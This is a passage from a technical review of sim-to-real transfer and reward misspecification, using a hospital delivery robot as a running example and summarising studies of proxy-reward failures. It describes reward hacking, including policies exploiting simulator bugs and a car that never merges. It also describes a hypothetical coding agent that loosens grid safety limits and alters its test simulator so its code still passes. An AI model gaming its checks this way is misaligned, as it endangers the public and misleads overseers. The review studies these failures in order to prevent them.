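Turning sliding off in Habitat lowered the scores of both groups, so part of the problem was that lenient collision handling had raised scores even for models that never trained with sliding. Scores fell more for the models that had trained with it, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit it. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. In this room, however, the models trained with sliding did slightly better on the real robot than the others, although the two groups also differed in how much movement error they had trained with.

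The correlation of 0.844 is probably an overestimate. The team picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine models and real runs that produced the figure, and did not check it on new models or in a new room. Even without this problem, nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual approximate 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.97.

Truong, Chernova and Batra nevertheless relied on the earlier study in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2021). They could not run real-world trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they tested their method by moving policies from one version of Habitat to another with added noise. They turned sliding off and cited the earlier study as a reason to expect the results to hold on a robot. However, that study had compared nine fixed models, not methods for adapting to the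 real world.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A high correlation between simulator and real scores supports using the simulator to choose between policies, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen policy works. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in a simulator and 9%, 8% and 7% of the time in reality, the correlation is 1, but none of them is fit for use.

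A high correlation between simulator scores and true scores doesn't guarantee that training will select the best route. The delivery robot's routes A, B and C scored 10, 12 and 9 in the simulator, and their true scores were 9, 6 and 2, which gives a correlation of 0.40. Adding a fourth route on which the robot delivers nothing, has ten collisions an hour and passes nobody closely, so that it scores −100 on both measures, would raise the correlation to 0.999. Training on simulator scores would still select route B over the better route A.

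*SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for generating simulated scenes, therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this measure finds the largest real score difference between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. Of the three original routes, A and B are in the wrong order and differ by 3 points, while C is in its correct place, so the MMRV is (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2 points. Adding the terrible fourth route lowers it only to 1.5.

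### Robot arms

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulated benchmarks with the same real robot. It tests five policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks under changes in lighting, layout, wording or objects, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The correlation between simulated and real results, averaged over the kinds of change each benchmark supports, was 0.402 for SIMPLER, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.785 for REALM.

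These averages combine very different results. In VLA-Arena, the correlation was 0.987 when the wording changed and 0.241 when the visual appearance changed. Under the visual changes, the policy that did worst in reality came second in the simulator. Each real success rate, for one policy on one task under one kind of change, came from five trials, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning the policies on ten REALM demonstrations per task raised the rank correlation (the same formula applied to rankings instead of scores) from 0.700 to 0.875. With 20 demonstrations, the simulator showed less accurately which changes hurt each policy than it had without fine-tuning, probably because the policies overfitted to the simulated tasks and became less sensitive to changes such as new wording.

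Simulators built from recordings of the actual scene often predict real scores better. In *DREAM* (2026), the correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, and the simulated ranking matched the real one on both. But the study compared only three policies, and a random ranking of three is right one time in six. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks using a simulator learned from data, though its simulated scores were slightly too high.

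Visual details can affect how well a simulator's scores predict real ones. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs scenes from real images. Without the step that matches simulated colours to real ones, the correlation between simulated and real scores for pushing a T-shaped block was 0.529, lower than the 0.649 of the standard simulator IsaacLab. The reconstructed scenes were also useful for deciding when to stop training. For one policy that packed toys, success peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot.

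The most relevant result for the hospital comes from *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark that counts safety violations as well as successes. It tested three policies in four matched settings, with 30 trials per policy and setting in the simulator and another 30 on a real arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for the rate of violations. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in the simulator and on the real arm, so the simulator did reveal a real kind of accident. But it gave almost no information about how often accidents would happen, which a hospital needs to know to weigh collisions against deliveries.

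### Driving

Much of the evidence on driving compares one simulator with another rather than with real roads. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a simulator that generates camera video as the car drives, and claims that it ranks driving policies in the same order as NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. Whether the ranking holds on real roads therefore also depends on NuRec's accuracy. NuRec is least reliable when the car leaves the recorded route, which is where a generative simulator is supposed to have the greatest advantage.

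*Cam2Sim* (2026) tested the same driving system in the real world, in a standard simulator, and in a simulator with camera images reconstructed from real ones, with three runs in each. The reconstructed images brought the car's path closer to its real path than the standard simulator did, but the result is preliminary because there were so few runs.

Simulated results can also make road tests more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests, such as intersections and stops, replayed two seconds of each recording, then let the policy drive in simulation for the next eight. Measures such as distance from the centre of the lane correlated highly with those from the real car. If the correlation across events is 0.9, adding a large number of simulated events can reduce the variance of the real-world estimate by up to 81%, about as much as doing five times the road testing. This correlation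 is across events for one policy, so it doesn't show that the simulator ranks different policies correctly.

Scoring a policy on recorded drives takes fewer resources than running it in a simulator. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that such scores correlate poorly with how the policy drives once it is in control. Giving more weight to moments when the model is uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator, and tests on a small-scale physical platform also supported the method.

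### Playing Breakout through a camera

A policy can also fail in the real world without exploiting a simulator flaw. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a test of this for the "autonomous Internet of Things" (AIoT), networks of sensors and devices that act without human control. One computer runs the video game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. A second computer films the screen with a camera and sends key presses through a circuit board that imitates a keyboard. The parts, excluding the computers, cost less than 400 US dollars.

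The team used three versions of the task. In simulation, the agent receives exact screen images, and the game waits for each action. In the "real-world input" version, the images come from the camera but the game still waits. In the full real-world version, the game runs continuously at 60 frames per second, and each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, or about seven frames. Zhou and colleagues trained one agent in each version for 10 million steps, which took 0.3, 8.2 and 19.1 days. They measured performance as

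$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}},$$

so random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. The table shows the average of the middle half of 100 test games.

| Agent trained in | Simulation | Camera input | Full real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.61 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| Camera input | not reported | 0.65 | not reported |
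| Full real system | not reported | not reported | 0.49 |

The simulation-trained agent played far better than a human in simulation but barely better than chance on both real systems. Replacing exact images with camera images was enough to cause the drop, even though the game still waited for the agent to act. The camera images were slightly blurred, darker and distorted, but a person could still play using them.

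Zhou and colleagues report a gap of 11.6 between the simulated and real scores. Because the agent scored almost nothing in reality, this gap mainly reflects how well it played in simulation. A weaker agent that scored 2 in simulation and almost nothing in reality would have a gap of about 2. The real scores and the comparison with agents trained on the real systems are more informative. The comparison shows that the same learning algorithm can learn to play the game through a camera.

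Training on the real system didn't make the agents robust. When the team moved the camera crop up by five pixels, the scores of 0.65 and 0.49 both fell to about 0.02. The team also states, without giving figures, that agents trained on one copy of the platform usually transfer poorly to another, and advises other researchers to build their own copy and train on it. All three agents were trained with a standard algorithm and no randomised images, so the benchmark shows how bad the gap can be without a remedy but doesn't test how much of it a remedy could close.

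### What a simulator should match

If simulators can't be perfect, their designers have to decide which errors matter. Dann and colleagues set out four things that a simulator could match:

| What matches reality | What this guarantees | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories, under every policy | Correct returns for any reward computed from the trajectory | Infeasible in large or continuous environments |
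| One-step transitions, where relevant policies go | A limit on the error in those policies' values | Small errors can add up over many steps |
| The value of every policy of interest | A limit on how much the simulator's best policy can lose | Applies only to the given reward and policies |
| The value of the best policy | The best achievable score is right | A different policy may achieve it |

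A "digital twin" is meant to match real trajectories, which requires copying even the details that don't affect any decision. For example, if a television in a hospital ward shows static, a simulator that leaves out the static has the wrong trajectories but can still score every delivery route correctly.

The second criterion needs very small errors. Dann and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's simulated and real value by

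$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{(largest one-step error)},$$

where the one-step error is the largest difference between the simulated and real probability of any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can range from 0 to 100. To guarantee that no value is off by more than 1, every one-step error has to be below 0.0001.

Matching policy values gives a more direct guarantee. If every policy's simulated value is within $\epsilon$ of its real value, the policy that scores best in simulation has a real value at most $2\epsilon$ below that of the best policy. In the worst case, the simulated value is $\epsilon$ too high for the chosen policy and $\epsilon$ too low for the one that is really best. For the delivery robot, the largest difference is 7 points, on route C, so the guarantee limits the loss to 14 points. The actual loss from choosing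 B over A is 3 points.

It isn't enough for a simulator's best score to match the real best score. The hospital's best route is A, with a true score of 9. If a simulator gave B a score of 9 and A a score of 5, its best score would also be 9, but the engineers would choose B.

### Training a simulator against exploitation

Dann and colleagues choose policy values as the target, and look for the simulator $\hat M$ that makes the worst mismatch with the real environment $M$ as small as possible:

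$$\min_{\hat M}\, \max_{\pi}\, \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|.$$

The inner maximum is taken over all policies, including any that exploit a flaw, and is reached by the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong. Searching for that policy directly is difficult, so the paper replaces the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A data-collecting policy acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error at that step. The paper proves that, if predicted values change smoothly with the state, the simulator's largest error in a policy's value is at most a constant times the highest total prediction error that any data-collecting policy can collect.

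The method repeats three steps. A network called a critic learns to distinguish real next states from simulated ones, the simulator learns to make them harder to distinguish, and the data-collecting policy goes where the difference is still large. The optimization that normally leads a policy to exploit simulator errors here leads it to collect the data needed to correct them.

In tests on five simulated control tasks, the new method reduced prediction error in sensitive situations, such as contact with the ground, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. Average error fell in four tasks but rose in the fifth, a pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it could collect new data in the difficult situations, while the standard simulator was trained only on the initial data, which contained few of them. The method could also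 sample transitions from any state, which a physical robot can't do.

In a second, fairer experiment, both methods had a million steps in the target environment to collect data and build a simulator. The standard method collected its data with a policy that maximised the task reward. The team then trained a new policy entirely inside each learned simulator and tested it in the target environment. Policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained with the standard method failed on three. A policy that maximises the task reward rarely tries other behaviour, so the simulator is built with little data on that behaviour and can be wrong about it. The next policy can then exploit the error.

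However, the "real" environment in these experiments was also a simulator (MuJoCo in the second one). They show that the method can simulate another simulator, but they don't test whether it can handle worn gears, drifting sensors or missing quantities. On a physical robot, a policy that earns reward for prediction errors would steer the robot toward the situations the simulator predicts worst. In a hospital, those could well be encounters with people. Most of the analysis also assumes the reward is known, so it doesn't help when the reward leaves something out.

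## How simulator features can misstate the goal

A reward can misstate the goal even when all its features are accurate. The hospital robot's simulator counts deliveries and collisions perfectly, but training on those counts selects route B over the better route A. To tell this problem apart from a sensing error, we can imagine replacing every feature in the reward with its exact real-world value and ranking the policies again. If that corrects the ranking, the measurements were at fault; otherwise the reward is at fault, and better sensors won't fix it.

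More accurate measurements can make a policy slightly worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to set social-distancing rules in a simulated pandemic, using a reward that left out political cost. More random testing gave the policy a more accurate picture of the infection. The training reward stayed about the same, but the true reward, which includes political cost, fell slightly.

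### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort reward errors into three kinds, which they explain with the example of a city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions:

- Misweighting: the reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong importance. If it penalises acceleration too lightly, cars will burn too much fuel.
- Ontological error: the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept. Congestion could mean long average commutes or low average speed, and a policy can improve one while making the other worse.
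- Scope error: the reward measures a quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

The engineers could make all three mistakes with the hospital robot. If they gave collisions a weight of −2 when the hospital meant −10, training would select route C, the worst of the three routes. If they rewarded distance driven instead of deliveries, the robot could earn a high reward by circling the building. If they counted close passes only in the main corridor, the robot could learn to squeeze past people in the side corridors.

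These categories overlap. Pan and colleagues count the missing political cost as an ontological error, but one could just as naturally call it a weight of zero. Whether the simulator computes the missing quantity matters more to an engineer. If it does, adding the quantity to the reward may take one line of code; otherwise, someone has to extend the simulator first.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulators, trained policies on each, and scored them with the true reward. They also varied the number of parameters in the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

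| Simulator | True reward | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind | True reward fell? | Sharp drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
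| Pandemic | Low economic, health and political cost | Health penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Same | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | High score, smooth movement | Movement penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | High score | Survival with little shooting replaces score | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose control | Low treatment cost | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

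The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply at a certain network size, where the proxy reward jumped and the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. An engineer who tested only smaller networks and extrapolated the trend would have had little warning of the drop.

A "no" in the table doesn't mean the proxy was safe. In Riverraid, when the movement penalty was too small, longer training first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true one. In one traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed and let the policy choose its acceleration more finely. The proxy reward hardly changed, but the true reward fell.

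### The car that never merges

In the traffic simulator, human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The trained policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and the cars directly ahead of and behind them. In one task, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a highway. The true reward penalises long commutes, while the proxy rewards a high average speed.

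Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the autonomous car on the ramp and never merged.

A made-up example shows how stopping a car on the ramp can raise the average speed while making the average commute longer. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 3 kilometres to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds, and the average speed rises to 600/21 = 28.6 metres per second. But the ramp car never arrives, and after it has waited an hour, the average commute is 267 seconds. The stopped car lowers the average speed by only 1/21 however long it waits, while the average commute grows without limit.

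Average speed is a sensible measure in ordinary traffic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) later studied the same merging task with a policy that imitates human drivers and found that higher average speed was correlated with shorter commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so a designer who had only watched human traffic would have had no reason to doubt the proxy.

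Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found a negative correlation between the two rewards in this task. They sampled 30 runs from their own policies, early and late in training, so the results may differ only because the policies drove differently. In the other environments where they measured it, the correlation was positive and usually strong, but the true reward could still fall. A positive correlation under one policy therefore doesn't show that a reward is safe to maximise.

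### Lockdowns before anyone is ill

The pandemic simulator models infections in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day, the policy receives test results but not the true number of infections. It then tightens, loosens or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy reward combines public health and the economic burden of restrictions, and the true reward also includes political cost.

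Larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks scored very well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of illness may cause public unrest.

That judgement is open to dispute. Under the larger network's policy, fewer people fell seriously ill and restrictions were lighter on average, so some health officials might well prefer it. Whether the policy counts as misaligned depends entirely on the political-cost term and its weight.

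### Cheap insulin or safe insulin

The glucose simulator extends an FDA-approved model of patients with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. They show a policy whose doses are typically only slightly smaller than an acceptable controller's. The effects of these small differences accumulate, so the patient's glucose usually ends up far outside the healthy range.

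Pan and colleagues had reversed the roles of these two goals, using health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. With emergency visits at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, their treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented.

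The same low-risk, high-cost treatment is therefore a failure in one study and roughly the intended result in the other. The studies use the goals of different patients, and neither is wrong about its simulator.

Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how much damage the proxies could do by comparing policies trained on them with a reference policy, a known and acceptable baseline. The reference policy imitated a standard model of human driving for traffic, a mix of real government strategies and hand-written ones for the pandemic, and an existing insulin controller for glucose. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose, where higher is better.

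| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy reward | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The policies trained on the true reward beat the reference policy in all three simulators, so the poor results in the middle row come from the proxies rather than a weak learning algorithm. However, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings partly to produce these failures so that they could test remedies. The table therefore shows how bad the outcome can be, but it doesn't show how often to expect it.

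The simulator computes all of these "true" rewards, including the commute time, the political cost and the health risk, just as it computes the proxies. The experiments therefore show that maximising one simulator score can ruin another, but not whether either score matches what drivers, citizens or patients want. They also can't include a quantity that the simulator doesn't model, like the hospital's close passes, because there would be no true reward to plot.

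### A wrong reward that worked

In Riverraid, a player flies a plane along a river and scores points by destroying enemies. One of Pan and colleagues' proxies rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting. Larger networks shot less, but their scores went up because they steered better, survived much longer and earned points for passing checkpoints.

Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. A plane that never moves survives and has nothing to shoot at, so the proxy reward was high. The exploit required both the simulator bug and the flawed reward, since the bug would not have helped if the agents had been rewarded for the actual score.

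### When leaving something out must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which an incomplete reward is certain to make people worse off. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes that people value, each scaled so that more is better. For the hospital, these could be deliveries, freedom from collisions and distance from people. The model assumes that:

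- People's utility $U$ rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$.
- The machine maximises a proxy utility that rises with each of $J$ attributes, where $J < L$, and ignores the rest.
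- The machine changes the world gradually and eventually gets the proxy utility as high as possible.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy utility, so the state would not be final.

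This can be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content, where utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
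|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Possible state on the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value. An engineer who checked after a week might conclude that the proxy was working well. If the website had instead started with a value of 1 for everything, the incomplete proxy would have raised its utility from 4 to 14.14.

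A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, however low, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is compact (here, essentially, that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction). Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below every such $u$, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, compactness here means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

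Diminishing returns can produce this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resource cost of an extra unit never falls below some positive amount. More and more of the proxy attributes is then worth less and less, while the omitted ones continue to fall.

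Without diminishing returns, the guarantee can fail. If utility is $s_1 + s_2$ and the only limit is $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$, an agent rewarded only for $s_1$ will raise $s_1$ and lower $s_2$ forever. Utility can still stay at 10, because people value each unit of $s_1$ gained as much as the unit of $s_2$ lost.

Other assumptions fail in the examples above. In Riverraid, survival and score didn't compete, so improving one raised the other. In traffic, smaller networks never found the policy that maximised average speed, so the cars they controlled continued to merge. The hospital has only three routes, not a continuous range. Training selects route B, which has 12 close passes an hour, rather than route C, which has 14, so the omitted attribute doesn't reach its worst value. The number of people in the building also limits the number of close passes, so the loss can't grow forever.

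Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that if people can require the machine to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, a suitable proxy can only make people better off. But a robot must be able to count its close passes to keep their number constant, and the hospital's simulator can't count them.

People could instead replace the proxy or switch the machine off at regular intervals. In the worst case this isn't enough, because the machine might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. If the machine never wastes resources in this way and changes the world slowly enough, people can make steady progress by rewarding whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity.

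### How much a safe reward has to specify

Omissions from a reward can be harmful, so a designer needs to know how complete the reward has to be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a minimum amount of information that a safe reward must contain. The paper considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them, and an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

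Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between two values. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward for a policy that has no information about the world or its designer's goals. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward for a highly capable robot with a randomly generated goal. This robot is much more dangerous because it may rearrange the world to suit that goal.

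To stay above the threshold, the proxy reward $\hat r$ must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the uninformed goal. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and one that lands heads with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages. If most outcomes are out of reach, the reward has to identify many safe ones so that at least one is achievable.

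Whether this amount is large depends on the inputs. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, the second factor is 2.33 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than some photo files.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the numbers could be much larger. Specifying one outcome, such as the entire future record of a software system, might take terabytes, and a safe reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For the second factor alone to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but the conclusion that a safe reward is impractical depends on these estimates.

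The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Rewards built on features violate this assumption. If the hospital's true reward is a weighted sum of three features, the three weights determine the value of every possible outcome, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limit and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups with equal rewards. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, because if similar outcomes are either all achievable or all out of reach, reaching any outcome in a group may be just as unlikely as reaching a single one. This version still assumes that knowing one group's reward doesn't help predict another's. The disagreement is therefore about whether a short list of features can capture what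 people value. That seems plausible for a delivery robot on three known routes, but much less so for a system that can affect almost anything.

The main example is a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent relaxes the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both features now look excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up. Engineers could fix either problem once they noticed it, but to prevent such problems they would have to think of every such strategy in advance.

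The paper also proves that a limited agent can benefit from even a poor reward. No matter how few bits the designer provides, some proxy reward and some strength of optimisation give a better expected result than $V_0$, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. This fits Pan and colleagues' results, where smaller networks often earned more true reward. However, the theorem proves only that a suitable strength exists, so a designer would still have to find it.

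### Measuring what the features hide

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, we can calculate how much of the goal lies outthe available features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that imitates an expert but has access to fewer or different features. The true reward is $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, where the weight vector $w^*$ is scaled to length 1. The learner receives only $A\phi(s)$, where the matrix $A$ might, for instance, keep some features and drop the rest.

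A direction $v$ in feature space is invisible to the learner if $Av = 0$. The teaching risk is the largest part of the true weights that lies in an invisible direction:

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\; \lVert v \rVert \le 1} w^* \cdot v.$$

A teaching risk of 0 means that the learner's features capture everything the reward depends on, and 1 means that they capture none of it. Suppose that the learner's policy $\pi_L$ matches the expert's policy $\pi_T$ perfectly on every feature the learner has. Their true scores can then differ by at most

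$$|w^* \cdot (\mu(\pi_T) - \mu(\pi_L))| \le \rho(A; w^*)\, \lVert \mu(\pi_T) - \mu(\pi_L) \rVert,$$

where $\mu$ again stands for a policy's feature expectations. The proof follows directly from the definition, since the whole difference between the two policies lies in invisible directions.

The delivery robot's true weights are (1, −10, −0.5), and its simulator hides only the third feature. The hidden part of the weights is (0, 0, −0.5), so the teaching risk is 0.5 in the hospital's points. Suppose a fourth route has 10 deliveries, no collisions and 12 close passes an hour. It looks the same in the simulator as route A, which has 2 close passes. The routes differ by 10 close passes, so the bound allows their true scores to differ by up to 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. Route A's true score is 9 and the fourth route's is 4, a difference of exactly 5.

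Haug and colleagues' definition requires weights of length 1. Dividing the hospital's weights by their length, about 10.06, gives a strict teaching risk of about 0.05, and the bound is still 5 points after converting back. The low risk is not very reassuring, because it comes mainly from the large weight on collisions. That weight doesn't help the robot choose between A and B, since neither has any collisions.

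The value also depends on the units. If the hospital counted collisions per ten hours instead of per hour, the same goal would have a collision weight of −1. The weights would then be (1, −1, −0.5), with length 1.5, and the strict teaching risk would rise to 0.33 without any change to the robot or the building. Teaching risk is therefore more useful for comparing sets of features in fixed units than as an absolute measure of safety.

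When the learner matches the visible features only to within $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho(A; w^*) \cdot \operatorname{diam} \mu(\Pi),$$

where $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales a vector perpendicular to the invisible directions, and $\operatorname{diam} \mu(\Pi)$ is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. For the delivery robot, $\sigma(A) = 1$. Routes A and B differ by two deliveries, so $\varepsilon$ is about 2. If the three routes are the only policies, the bound is about 26 points, compared with an actual difference of 3.

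Haug and colleagues show how imitation can go wrong in a row of five squares with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle square, which has no reward, so its teaching risk is 1. The best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two squares. The mirror-image policy alternates between the two worst squares but visits the middle equally often, so a learner that copies the expert's visits to the middle could adopt either one. The expert can limit the possible damage by demonstrating a worse policy that moves to the middle and then alternates between it and the square on its right. The worst imitation then alternates between the middle and the square on its left, avoiding the lowest reward.

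They also tested learners with randomly chosen views of a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features. Performance varied less when the teaching risk was low, as the theory predicts. But many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, especially when later rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones. In that case, a learner has time to travel, so it only needs to know about one good place, even a distant one.

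Teaching risk can also help decide which feature to add, for instance by installing a sensor. In Haug and colleagues' tests, choosing the feature that reduced the risk most worked much better than choosing at random. It worked almost as well as simulating the whole learning process for every candidate feature, and took far less computing time. But calculating the risk requires the true weights, including those on the missing features. The hospital could calculate it because it already knew it cared about close passes. Engineers who hadn't thought of close passes would leave them out of the weights they took to be true, and would calculate a teaching risk of zero.

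## Correcting a goal written in simulator features

When nobody has thought of a missing feature, information about it must come from outside the simulator, often from a person who watches the robot and objects to something it does. Engineers can use that person's feedback to add the feature to the reward. They can also leave the reward unchanged but treat it as uncertain, and keep the robot away from behaviour that the simulator gave them no evidence about.

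### Teaching a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. The robot's reward has no feature for distance from the laptop, so a person pushes the arm aside. A method that only adjusts the weights would have to fit the push using existing features, such as height above the table, and could learn something irrelevant.

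The robot therefore checks whether its features can explain the push. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, as Bobu and colleagues describe in the longer 2022 version of the study. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably reacting to something else. For instance, when a nurse shoves the delivery robot away from a patient, the shove changes neither deliveries nor collisions. Not pushing at all would have had the same effect on those two features, so a feature is probably missing.

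The robot then prompts the person for feature traces. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong (directly above the laptop) to one where it is weak (a comfortable distance away). The person doesn't have to assign a number to any state, because the method assumes only that the feature gets weaker along the way. Every earlier state in the trace should therefore have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 31 states gives 465 such comparisons, and ten such traces give 4,650.

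A small neural network $\phi$ learns the feature from these pairs. Its training uses the same probability formula as Bıyık and Sadigh's comparisons of runs, with the difference $\phi(s) - \phi(s')$ between two states in place of $w \cdot \Delta$, so it allows for an unsteady hand. A second term in the loss pushes all the starting states towards one value and all the end states towards another, since otherwise the values in separate traces could drift apart. The robot adds the feature to its list and then uses the original push to work out the feature's weight.

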